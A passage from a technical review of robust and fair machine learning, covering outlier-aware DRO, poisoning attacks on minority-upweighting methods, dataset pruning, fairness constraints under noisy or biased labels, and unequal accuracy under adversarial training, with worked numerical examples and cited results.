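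Their remedy, DORO, combines the two opposite rules. One version builds on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a form of DRO that minimizes the average loss on the worst share $\alpha$ of the examples. In each batch of training data, DORO first drops the share $\varepsilon$ with the highest loss, then applies CVaR to the rest. The table shows worst-group accuracy on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model has to classify as toxic or harmless:

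| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO relies on wrong labels having higher losses than rare cases. In the 1,000-example calculation, if the 50 wrong labels had the highest losses, dropping the top 5% would remove exactly those and leave all 40 difficult minority examples for CVaR. If the losses of the two groups were mixed together, it would also remove about 22 of the 40 minority examples.

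The setting of $\varepsilon$ therefore matters a great deal for small groups. On CelebA, the best setting was 0.5% of the data, while the smallest group made up only about 0.8%. Larger values eventually reduced worst-group accuracy. Zhai and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the worst group's average loss $R_{\max}$ in the clean data:

$$R_{\max} \le \max\left\{\, 3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}, \;\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}} \,\right\}$$

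Here $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$ is the quantity that DORO minimizes, $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share of the data and $\sigma$ bounds the root-mean-square loss. With CelebA's values of $\alpha = 0.008$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the second term is about $27\sigma$, so the limit is very loose for a group that small. DORO also still needs group labels for choosing the best model. Zhai and colleagues used them on a validation set (data held back for comparing models) and found no satisfactory way to choose without them.

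Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that this family of DRO methods may amplify outliers because it gives more weight to extreme examples. They use a different kind of DRO, which guards against shifts that move examples a limited distance instead of changing their weights. They prove that their algorithm's error grows only with the square root of the corrupted share, even if an attacker chooses which examples to replace. The proof covers generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, but not neural networks. The algorithm also can't protect every small group, since an attacker who can replace 2% of the data can replace every member of a group that makes up 1%.

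### When an attacker imitates a minority

Data poisoning makes high-loss examples even more ambiguous because an attacker can design examples to be hard to learn. Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested Just Train Twice, a method that helps minority groups without needing group labels. It trains one model, treats the examples that model gets wrong as members of a neglected group, and repeats them many times when training a second model.

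Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues added poisoned pictures to Waterbirds, making up 1% of the training set. Each had a trigger and a wrong label, to teach the model to misclassify any picture with that trigger. Just Train Twice picked out 94.6% of the waterbirds on land, as intended, and only 5.0% of the majority pictures, but it also picked out 98.5% of the poisoned ones. Across the attacks and methods they tested, repeating the poisoned examples increased attack success by 15 to 97 percentage points. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no rule based on loss can separate poisoned examples from legitimate minority ones.

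Defences against poisoning make the opposite mistake of removing minority examples along with poisoned ones. One defence, EPIc, repeatedly removes examples that look isolated from the rest during training. Worst-group accuracy was 41% when EPIc removed minority examples and 55% when the researchers prevented it from doing so.

Combining a defence against poisoning with a method for helping minority groups did not solve the problem. A defence strict enough to stop the attack left too few minority examples for the second method to work with. A more lenient defence let through poisoned examples, which the second method then amplified.

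### Pruning a dataset to save computation

Developers also discard examples to reduce the computation training requires. Dataset pruning trains a preliminary model, scores each example by how useful it seems, and keeps only the top-scoring share. Many scores measure difficulty, so pruning often keeps hard examples and discards easy ones, the reverse of trimming. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, found that existing pruning methods generally did little for the classes on which models do worst, and sometimes harmed them badly, even though keeping hard examples might seem good for rare groups.

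Dynamic Uncertainty favours examples on which the model's confidence fluctuates during training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, it gave one network the best average accuracy of the methods tested, but very poor accuracy on the worst class. When it kept only 10% of the data, it removed some classes entirely. These tended to be the classes the model already found hardest.

Their alternative, DRoP, sets a quota for each class and then chooses examples within the class at random. If $r_k$ is the preliminary model's accuracy on class $k$ in a validation set, the share of the class to keep is proportional to its error rate:

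$$d_k \propto 1 - r_k$$

For example, if two classes have 500 pictures each and the model correctly classifies 90% of one and 60% of the other, DRoP would halve the dataset by keeping 100 pictures from the easier class and 400 from the harder one. When Vysogorets and colleagues discarded half of CIFAR-100 this way, worst-class accuracy rose from 35.8% with the full dataset to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than six percentage points.

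Some of that loss in average accuracy is unavoidable. In a simple case with two equally common classes, one of which has more varied examples, the rule with the best average accuracy misclassifies 4.8% of the uniform class and 12.1% of the varied class, or about 8.5% overall. The rule with the best worst-class accuracy misclassifies 9.1% of each. Ordinary training learns the second rule instead of the first if examples are randomly removed from the uniform class until the class sizes are proportional to their spreads.

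DRoP also worked for groups within classes. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy to about the level of several methods that train on the full dataset. Vysogorets and colleagues describe their work on groups as preliminary, since they mostly studied classes. Noisy labels could distort the quotas. If many of a class's validation labels are wrong, the class will look harder than it is, and DRoP will keep more of its training data, including the errors.

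### What breaks the tie

One way to tell wrong labels from rare cases is to use a better signal than loss. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags examples that a fully trained model classifies only precariously. On Waterbirds, the method found 70.4% of the minority pictures without using group labels, but 293 of the 462 flagged pictures came from the majority. The paper argues that giving some majority pictures extra weight does little damage. That is reasonable if their labels are correct, but less so if some of the flagged examples are mislabeled.

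Influence functions estimate how much each training example affects a model's predictions. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) flipped 20% of the labels in one class of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and detected nearly 90% of the flipped labels. In a set of chest X-rays, the mislabelled images consistently had higher influence scores. These results show that the scores can find wrong labels, but not whether the scores also flag rare examples with correct labels. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, explains that both kinds of example strongly influence the model's prediction for themselves. Of the two, only a useful rare example also helps the model get at least one test example right. A developer therefore needs test examples with trustworthy labels, including some from the rare group, to tell the two kinds apart.

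Extra information, such as group labels, therefore helps more than a more sophisticated score. In the 1,000-example calculation, a developer who knew each example's group could give extra weight to all 100 minority examples instead of the high-loss pool. This would reduce the share of extra weight that falls on wrong labels from 56% to 5%. Group DRO is similar in that it reweights whole groups.

Group labels help much less if the labelling errors are concentrated in the minority. If all 50 wrong labels belonged to minority examples, half of the extra weight would go to mislabelled examples. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, found that even a method designed to handle both noisy labels and neglected groups fails under this kind of noise. The method corrects each label using similar examples, which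 doesn't work when many of those are also mislabelled.

Their own method, POTER, uses a small validation set with correct labels and known groups. From this set, they build a reference distribution in which minority groups have a large share. They then calculate how costly it would be to turn the training data into the reference data by moving each example to similar ones with the same label. The calculation gives every training example a score $f_i$, which is high if extra copies of that example would make the two distributions harder to match. The training weight is

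$$w_i \propto e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ here controls how sharply the weights differ. A correctly labelled waterbird on land closely resembles reference pictures with the same label, so it gets a high weight. If somebody has labelled it a landbird, POTER compares it with landbirds, which it resembles less, and its weight should fall. Jo and colleagues report better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, including when the noise was concentrated in minority groups. POTER does depend on a separate model to judge which pictures are similar, and on a validation set that represents every group.

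*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a small set with group labels, but weights the remaining examples by their estimated influence on performance on that set. Nearly all mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero, while most correctly labelled minority examples received higher weights than majority examples. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the reweighted data were corrupted. The paper concludes that developers with a limited annotation budget should spend more of it on the quality of the small set.

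Having people relabel the doubtful examples is a more direct solution. Whang and colleagues describe collecting several labels per example and taking a majority vote. In the 1,000-example calculation, collecting three new labels for each of the 90 examples in the pool would take 270 labels, compared with 3,000 for the whole dataset. If annotators made independent mistakes 5% of the time, the majority vote would be wrong 0.7% of the time, or for less than one of the 90 examples on average. The developer could then correct the 50 wrong labels before giving the 40 difficult minority examples more weight.

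Annotators' mistakes aren't always independent, though. If three people who don't speak a dialect all mistake a friendly remark for an insult, their vote will confirm the wrong label. So for rare groups, who relabels the examples matters as well as how many labels each example gets.

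## Fairness constraints trained on wrong or biased labels

A developer who wants a model to treat groups equally can limit the gap between them directly. Training then looks for the lowest average loss among the models that stay within the limit:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta; x_i, \tilde{y}_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |F_A(\theta) - F_B(\theta)| \le \delta$$

Here $\tilde{y}_i$ is the recorded label, $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the rates to compare, and $\delta$ is the largest gap the developer will accept. For equal opportunity, $F$ is the true-positive rate. Equalized odds adds the same limit for the false-positive rate. Training methods enforce these limits in different ways. FairBatch, for example, changes each group's share of the training batches. All of these methods compute the rates from recorded labels, so wrong labels distort the fairness constraint as well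 as the loss.

Suppose a company has records of 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 people in each group are qualified. A's records are correct, but a hiring manager marked 15 of B's qualified applicants as unqualified. A perfect classifier accepts exactly the 50 qualified people in each group. According to the records, though, it wrongly accepts 15 of the 65 "unqualified" people in B. The table shows how the perfect classifier scores on these records, and how it would score if the manager had instead marked 15 unqualified people as qualified:

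| Records | Positive rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, all correct | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Group B, 15 qualified people marked unqualified | 50% | 100% (35 of 35) | 23% (15 of 65) |
| Group B, 15 unqualified people marked qualified | 50% | 77% (50 of 65) | 0% (0 of 35) |

If the manager overlooked qualified people, the perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds. With $\delta = 0$, the smallest change that satisfies equalized odds is to raise A's false-positive rate to 23%, matching B's recorded rate, by accepting about 12 of A's 50 unqualified applicants. The error rates would then be equal in the records, but the real false-positive rates would be 23% in A and zero in B.

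### When equal opportunity corrects the labels

In this example, ordinary training would also find the perfect classifier, as long as nothing in the applications reveals which 15 people the manager misjudged. Most labels for B's qualified applicants are still right, so accepting those applicants matches more labels than rejecting them.

If the manager had misjudged 30 of the 50, ordinary training would reject all of B's qualified applicants, because rejecting them contradicts 20 records and accepting them contradicts 30. Under equal opportunity, a model that rejects B's qualified applicants must also reject A's, which contradicts 70 records in total. Accepting the qualified applicants in both groups still contradicts only 30, so the constraint restores the perfect classifier.

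Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved when this works. Let $r$ be B's share of the population, $\nu$ the share of B's positives that the records show as negative, and $\eta$ the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero if the features don't reveal everything. Training with equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big) > 0$$

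With 30 of 50 labels wrong, $r = 0.5$, $\nu = 0.6$ and $\eta = 0$, so the left-hand side is 0.4. If the best classifier were wrong about 30% of people ($\eta = 0.3$), the left-hand side would be −0.02, and training would reject everyone in both groups. A larger group A makes the condition easier to meet, because rejecting everyone then causes more errors on A's correct records. If B is at most a quarter of the population, the condition holds for any $\nu$ below 1 as long as $\eta$ is below one third.

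The proof assumes unlimited data, correct records for A, equal base rates, and a best classifier that is equally accurate for both groups. It also assumes that the wrong labels fall on B's qualified people at random, so that those still marked as qualified are a representative sample. Real prejudice may be more selective. If a classifier accepts 40 of the 50 qualified people in each group, its true-positive rate is 80%. If the 15 people the manager misjudged are all among B's 40, the rate calculated from B's recorded labels is 71%. If they include all ten whom the classifier rejects, it is 100%.

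Blum and Stangl also considered qualified members of B who are missing from the data. Equal opportunity and equalized odds can both correct this, and so can reweighting B's positive examples until the groups' base rates match. But reweighting can fail if labels are also wrong. Suppose 60 of B's 240 applicants are qualified, the data omit two thirds of the unqualified ones, and half of the qualified ones have wrong labels. The data then contain 120 people from B, of whom 30, or a quarter, have positive labels. This matches the true base rate, so there appears to be nothing to reweight. Equal opportunity still recovers the best classifier here.

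Blum and Stangl found demographic parity inadequate, but their counterexample involves missing people, whose absence changes a group's positive rate. Wrong labels alone leave that rate unchanged, as the table shows. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) derived exact conditions for demographic parity and extended the equal-opportunity result to cases where the best classifier's error rate varies from person to person.

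### When labels are wrong in both directions

Equal opportunity is more vulnerable when some unqualified people have positive labels. If labelling errors are random among people with the same true label, Sharma and Deshpande show that a group's recorded true-positive rate is

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}} = P(Y=1 \mid \tilde{Y}=1)\,\mathrm{TPR} + P(Y=0 \mid \tilde{Y}=1)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Suppose 20% of B's labels are wrong in each direction and A's are all correct. B's true-positive rate, measured against the recorded labels, is then $0.8\,\mathrm{TPR} + 0.2\,\mathrm{FPR}$. If the groups are otherwise identical and the classifier applies the same rule to both, their measured rates can match only if TPR equals FPR, which makes the classifier no better than random selection. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) proved this result in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*. A classifier that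 can use group membership can take the less drastic step of rejecting ten of A's 50 qualified applicants to match an apparent true-positive rate of 80% in B.

Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's labels in the Adult income data and left men's labels unchanged. Requiring equal true-positive rates then reduced accuracy for men from 80.4% to 73.0% and raised their false-positive rate from 47% to 84%. In a related test, training with an equalized-odds constraint left a gap of 0.5 percentage points on correctly labelled test data when the training labels were clean, and 7.2 points when they contained the same noise.

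One remedy is to correct the loss. Let $\epsilon^+$ be the share of a group's positives that the records show as negative, and $\epsilon^-$ the share of its negatives that they show as positive. For an example with a positive label, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde{L}(\theta; x, +) = \frac{(1-\epsilon^-)\,L(\theta; x, +) - \epsilon^+ L(\theta; x, -)}{1 - \epsilon^+ - \epsilon^-}$$

The formula for negative labels swaps the signs. In the example with 15 overlooked applicants, $\epsilon^+ = 0.3$ and $\epsilon^- = 0$. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, accepting one of B's 35 correctly labelled qualified applicants now has a loss of −0.43, and accepting one of the 15 overlooked applicants has a loss of 1. Accepting all 50 therefore has a total loss of zero, and rejecting all 50 has a total loss of 50, just as with correct labels.

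Wang and colleagues compared this correction with a second method, group peer loss, which subtracts a model's loss on randomly mismatched features and labels from the same group. They planted random errors in the training labels and estimated the error rates from the data. The table shows the largest gap in true- or false-positive rates between groups, in percentage points:

| Dataset and groups | Clean labels | Wrong labels, no correction | Corrected loss | Group peer loss |
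|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 0.5 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| COMPAS arrests, by race | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| COMPAS arrests, by race and sex | 5.9 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| COMPAS violent crime, by race and sex | 0.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 0.7 |
| German credit, by sex | 0.7 | 2.7 | 11.1 | 1.6 |
| Law school, by race | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Group peer loss narrowed the gap in all six cases. The corrected loss narrowed it in four and did badly on the small German dataset.

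These conditions favour both methods because the planted errors were random within each group and true label, as the methods assume. Wang and colleagues also adjust the fairness limit itself, using a formula that assumes predictions don't depend on the true label among people with the same recorded label. Good classifiers violate this assumption because they recognize qualified people even when their recorded labels are wrong. For the perfect classifier in the hiring example, the formula would estimate B's true-positive rate as 77%, when it is actually 100%.

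Correcting labels that are mostly right can also do harm. On the Adult dataset without planted errors, the corrected loss lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0%, and group peer loss lowered it to 81.2%. Both widened the gap from 0.5 to at least 3.5 points. A developer therefore needs some evidence about the labels before using either method. Wang and colleagues estimated error rates from cases where a model's confident predictions differed from the recorded labels, but this misses errors caused by the manager's prejudice if the model has learned it.

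### What an attacker can do

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, considered an attacker who can replace a random share $\alpha$ of the training examples with anything. They proved that in some learning problems no training method can reliably avoid extra unfairness, however much data it has. If the smaller group's share of the population is $P$, the attacker can widen the demographic-parity gap, with a probability of at least one half, by at least

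$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P(1-P)(1-\alpha)},\; 1\right\}$$

With 1% of the data corrupted, that is 2 points if the groups are equal in size, 6 points if the smaller group is 10% of the population, and 26 points if it is 2%.

The proof uses two possible populations that differ only in a few rare kinds of people. The attacker adds fake examples that make the data from both populations look the same, so the learner can't identify the fair classifier. In a variant of the proof, the resulting classifier is as accurate as possible but still unfair, so testing its accuracy wouldn't reveal the attack. These are worst cases in which the learner has only two classifiers to choose from. If it could also choose a classifier that rejects everyone, it could always satisfy demographic parity, but that classifier would be useless.

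Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, found that the limits are softer if the classifier may decide some cases at random. They calculated how much accuracy an attacker can take away, compared with the best fair classifier on clean data:

| Constraint | Accuracy lost when a share $\alpha$ is corrupt |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Proportional to $\alpha$, as with no constraint |
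| Calibration within each group | Proportional to $\alpha$ |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ |
| Equalized odds or predictive parity | Can stay large even if $\alpha$ is small |

Ignoring constant factors, corrupting 1% of the data costs about 1% of accuracy under demographic parity and up to 10% under equal opportunity.

Demographic parity does well because the effects of group size cancel out. An attacker can shift a smaller group's apparent positive rate further, but offsetting the shift changes a smaller share of all decisions. If group B is a tenth of the population, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can shift B's apparent positive rate by about nine points. The learner can offset this by randomly changing 9% of the decisions about B, which is less than 1% of all decisions.

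Equalized odds has no such protection. Suppose group B supplies 100 of 10,000 examples, and an attacker inserts a copy of each one with the opposite label. Any classifier treats an example and its copy the same way, so B's recorded true- and false-positive rates are always equal. Equalized odds then requires the two rates to be equal in A as well, so the classifier can do no better than random selection for either group.

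These results don't make demographic parity the best choice in general. It resists wrong labels because it ignores labels, which is also why Hardt and colleagues object to it. The comparison also leaves out any accuracy lost by enforcing demographic parity on clean data. Random decisions are also unacceptable in some fields. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) call them unjustifiable for clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is, in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*

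Experiments confirm that fairness constraints can make poisoning more damaging. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) simulated attackers who could choose which genuine records entered the training data, and stronger attackers who could also change labels. Models trained for equalized odds lost more accuracy than unconstrained models, and the loss was greatest when the constraint was strictest. The attacks exploited the smallest group, whose examples have unusual influence under such a constraint. The poisoned models satisfied equalized odds on their training data but could be less fair than unconstrained models on new data.

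Other attacks target fairness. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) reports an attack that made several kinds of model much less fair than earlier attacks had, with a similar or slightly larger loss of accuracy. Defences are less developed. Konstantinov and Lampert note that researchers had tested FR-Train, an adversarial training method, only against attacks on accuracy.

### Wrong or missing group membership

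Fair training also depends on records of who belongs to which group. Suppose a model accepts 60% of 900 people in group A and 40% of 100 people in group B, and 10% of the group entries are wrong at random. The records then list 180 people in group B, 90 of whom belong to A. The recorded acceptance rate for B is 50%, and the apparent gap is about 10 points instead of 20. A developer who allows a recorded gap of five points would allow a real gap of about ten. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that solves this by tightening the limit on the recorded gap to account for the error rate. A limit of zero needs no adjustment, because with random errors the recorded rates can be equal only if the real rates are equal.

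Errors that depend on the outcome are harder to handle. If 20 of the 40 accepted people in B leave the group question blank, B's recorded acceptance rate falls to 25%, so a fairness constraint will overcorrect. If 20 of the 60 rejected people leave it blank instead, the recorded rate rises to 50%, which hides half of the gap between the groups.

Konstantinov and Lampert list several methods that can recover a fair model when the group entries are wrong but the features and labels are correct. Celis and colleagues (2021) even allowed an attacker to choose which entries to change, but their results assume a minimum group size, as Blum and colleagues note.

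If group membership is missing, developers can guess it from a proxy such as surname or neighbourhood, but the errors are unlikely to be random. Distributionally robust optimization without group labels, which Hashimoto and colleagues used for autocomplete, does not require guessing but gives extra weight to mislabelled examples.

### Is the trade-off between fairness and accuracy real?

Researchers usually measure how a fairness constraint affects accuracy by comparing a constrained model with an unconstrained one on held-out data. If those data have the same biased labels as the training data, the constraint can appear to lower accuracy when it raises accuracy on the correct labels, or the reverse.

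In the hiring example, suppose the 15 overlooked applicants are the only people in B with trade certificates, which the manager dislikes. A classifier that has learned to reject them matches every record, so its recorded accuracy is 100%, but its real accuracy is 92.5%. It satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds on these records because it accepts everyone marked qualified and rejects everyone else. It violates demographic parity because it accepts 50 people from A and 35 from B. If the company closes this gap by accepting the 15 certificate holders, recorded accuracy falls to 92.5% and real accuracy rises to 100%. However, nothing in the records would lead training to choose those 15 over B's other 50 rejected applicants.

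Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) argue in *Unlocking Fairness* that researchers blame biased labels for unfairness when they design models, then treat the same labels as the truth when they evaluate those models. In their experiments, the trade-off between fairness and accuracy disappeared once the evaluation took label bias into account, and fairness often improved accuracy. Their evidence is limited, though, and one NeurIPS review of the paper objected that all the experiments used synthetic data. *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) cites Rodolfa and colleagues (2021), whose work on real-world problems questions whether the trade-off exists or is large.

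Fairness and accuracy can conflict even when the labels are correct. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that the labels are right but the features are less informative about the disadvantaged group. For example, test scores may be a poorer guide to ability for people who could not afford coaching. Suppose half of each group is qualified and scores follow bell curves. The average scores of qualified and unqualified people are three standard deviations apart in group A, but two in group B, the disadvantaged group. The most accurate cut-offs give a true-positive rate of 93% in A and 84% in B. Lowering B's cut-off until its rate also reaches 93% raises its false-positive rate from 16% to 31% and reduces its accuracy from 84% to 81%, a loss that relabelling could not avoid because the labels are already correct.

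Dutta and colleagues also proved that for any fair classifier that is suboptimal on the available data, there are ideal data on which it is both fair and optimal. But this only shows that such data could exist. The developer still needs a reason to think that the ideal data describe the world better than the available data.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, define a morally fair world as one in which protected attributes have no direct or indirect causal effect on outcomes. In such a world, base rates are equal across groups, so demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity do not conflict. They used two methods to make data resemble this world, and report that the trade-offs disappeared in simulations and in US mortgage data.

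However, the equal base rates follow from the definition and may not hold for today's loan applicants. If past discrimination has left one group with less savings, its members may really default more often, and their repayment records would accurately reflect an unjust situation. A bank that lends as if the injustice had never happened may be doing the right thing, but it will still bear the extra defaults. The argument that the trade-off is an illusion is much stronger when the label is a manager's opinion than when it records whether someone repaid.

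### When more data removes the trade-off

Chen and colleagues argue that developers should find out why a model is less accurate for one group before constraining it. They split the difference in error rates between groups into three parts:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\,\Delta_{\text{noise}} + \Delta_{\text{bias}} + \Delta_{\text{variance}}\,\right|$$

Noise is the error that would remain with the best use of the available features. Bias, in this statistical sense, is error from a model too simple to fit a group's pattern. Variance is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new features reduce noise.

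To predict how much more data would help, Chen and colleagues trained models on samples of different sizes and fitted a curve to each group's error rate:

$$\mathrm{error}(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c$$

The first term shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows, and $c$ is the error that remains. On the Adult dataset, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples reduced the gap in false-negative rates between men and women by 40%. With unlimited data, estimated gaps of about four points in false-negative rates and about eight points in false-positive rates would remain.

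Looking for subgroups with large gaps in error rates can suggest which features to collect. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that more detailed job categories might help, because "manager" may predict a man's salary better than a woman's. They found a similar pattern when predicting deaths in intensive care, where the error rate for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

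Collecting more data has its own drawbacks. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticizes researchers for uncritically assuming that gathering more information about marginalized people is a reasonable remedy.

Chen and colleagues also left biased labels out of their analysis, and collecting more examples does not correct such labels. If the company in the hiring example collected ten times as many records from the same manager, a perfect classifier would appear to make 150 mistakes among 650 rejected applicants, which is still 23%. The company would do better to have someone else reassess the original 65.

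## Adversarial training and unequal accuracy

A model trained with correct labels and equal treatment can still be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, makes models much harder to fool, but it works far better on some kinds of input than others and often reduces accuracy most on the kinds that were already hardest.

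### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training looks for the most damaging version of each training example within a small distance $r$, and minimizes the average loss on those versions:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x \,:\, \mathrm{dist}(x,\,x_i) \le r} L(\theta; x, y_i)$$

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network, so developers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at or near the original input and repeats the step

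$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta; x^{(t)}, y_i)\big)\Big)$$

For each pixel, the sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether more or less brightness would raise the loss. At each step, PGD moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ limits the pixel's total change from its original value to $r$. In a typical setup, brightness runs from 0 to 255, $\alpha$ is 2, $r$ is 8 and PGD takes ten steps. A pixel that starts at 100 therefore ends between 92 and 108.

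The training procedure then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the altered pictures, and attacks the next batch. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies this alternation with Danskin's theorem, from optimization. If the loss is smooth and the attack has found the alteration that maximizes it, an adjustment that reduces the loss on the altered picture also reduces the maximum loss. With ten attack steps, the defence requires ten extra gradient calculations for every one that ordinary training needs.

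### Why cats lose more than cars

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with equal numbers in each of ten classes. The table shows error rates for the two classes that were hardest under ordinary training and the two that were easiest:

| Pictures and training | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
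| Original pictures, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Attacked pictures, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked pictures, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

For cars, adversarial training raised error on original pictures by 4.3 points and lowered error under attack by 65.7 points. For cats, it raised error on original pictures by 23.5 points and lowered error under attack by only 17.3 points.

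Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that mostly the same classes were weak across network designs and training settings, which suggests that the cause lies mainly in the images. They suspect that cats and dogs do badly because the two look alike. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, still found cats to be the weakest class in 13 of 17 hardened CIFAR-10 models.

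The gap could just reflect a general loss of accuracy, since the error rates for cats and cars both roughly tripled. Xu and colleagues therefore analysed a simple case in which average accuracy hardly changes. It has two equally common classes, one more varied than the other, as in the earlier discussion of dataset pruning. Suppose a classifier uses one measurement per example. In the uniform class, the measurements follow a bell curve centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1. In the varied class, they are centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier assigns everything below a cut-off $c$ to the uniform class.

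If $f_U$ and $f_V$ are the heights of the two curves, the cut-off with the lowest average error is the point between the centres where $f_U(c) = f_V(c)$. Now suppose an attacker can shift any measurement by $r = 0.5$. Every example of the uniform class above $c - r$ becomes an error, as does every example of the varied class below $c + r$. The best cut-off against this attack satisfies

$$f_U(c - r) = f_V(c + r)$$

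At the original cut-off, the left-hand side is 0.20 and the right-hand side is 0.13, because the uniform class's curve rises more steeply towards its centre. Moving the cut-off towards the varied class therefore saves more examples than it loses. The first two rows below show the result, and the third row gives the cut-off that equalizes the two error rates on original inputs:

| Cut-off chosen for | Position | Original inputs: uniform / varied | Attacked inputs: uniform / varied | Average under attack |
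|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | −0.34 | 4.8% / 12.1% | 12.3% / 17.9% | 15.1% |
| Lowest error under attack | −0.08 | 2.8% / 14.9% | 7.8% / 21.5% | 14.6% |
| Equal error rates | −0.67 | 9.1% / 9.1% | 20.2% / 13.9% | 17.1% |

On the original inputs, hardening widens the gap from 7 points to 12 but raises the average error only from 8.5% to 8.8%. If the attacker could shift measurements by 1 instead of 0.5, the best cut-off would widen the gap to almost 18 points. Even under attack, hardening raises the varied class's error rate, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

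On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also made the easy classes less accurate on original pictures, which the example does not show. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) models the two classes as bell curves of the same shape but lets one be more common than the other. In this setting, robustness lowers accuracy for both classes, and the imbalance in their sizes widens the accuracy gap between them. A class can therefore have lower accuracy because its examples are varied or because there are few of them.

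### Protecting the weakest class

The simplest remedy is to give weak classes more weight in the loss. After each pass through the data, Benz and colleagues raised a class's weight by 0.05 if its accuracy was at or below the average and lowered it by 0.05 otherwise. Accuracy on cat images under attack rose by about 7 percentage points, but average accuracy under attack fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. They also tried a fixed weight for a single important class, such as pedestrians for a self-driving car. With ordinary training, giving cats a weight of 100 raised accuracy on cat images from 83.7% to 97.0% but lowered overall accuracy from 92.9% to 60.9%.

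Xu and colleagues obtained better results by splitting the errors under attack into two kinds. Some pictures are misclassified even before the attack. The boundary error comes from pictures close enough to the boundary between classes for the attack to push them across. Giving the boundary error for deer more weight reduced it but raised the error on original pictures of deer. Training against larger perturbations of deer reduced the boundary error without this side effect.

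Their second remedy therefore adjusts the perturbation size $r_k$ for each class $k$. If $B_k$ is the class's boundary error, $\tau$ the tolerated level and $\beta$ the speed of adjustment, the update is

$$r_k \leftarrow r_k \, e^{\beta (B_k - \tau)}$$

In the two-class example, training the varied class against shifts of 1 and the uniform class against shifts of 0.5 would move the cut-off back to −0.18. Under attacks of 0.5, the varied class's error would fall from 21.5% to 20.0%, and the uniform class's would rise from 7.8% to 9.4%. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues combined class weights with class-specific perturbation sizes. This cut the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5% and the average error under attack from 56.4% to 52.7%. Average accuracy on original pictures fell by 1.5 points.

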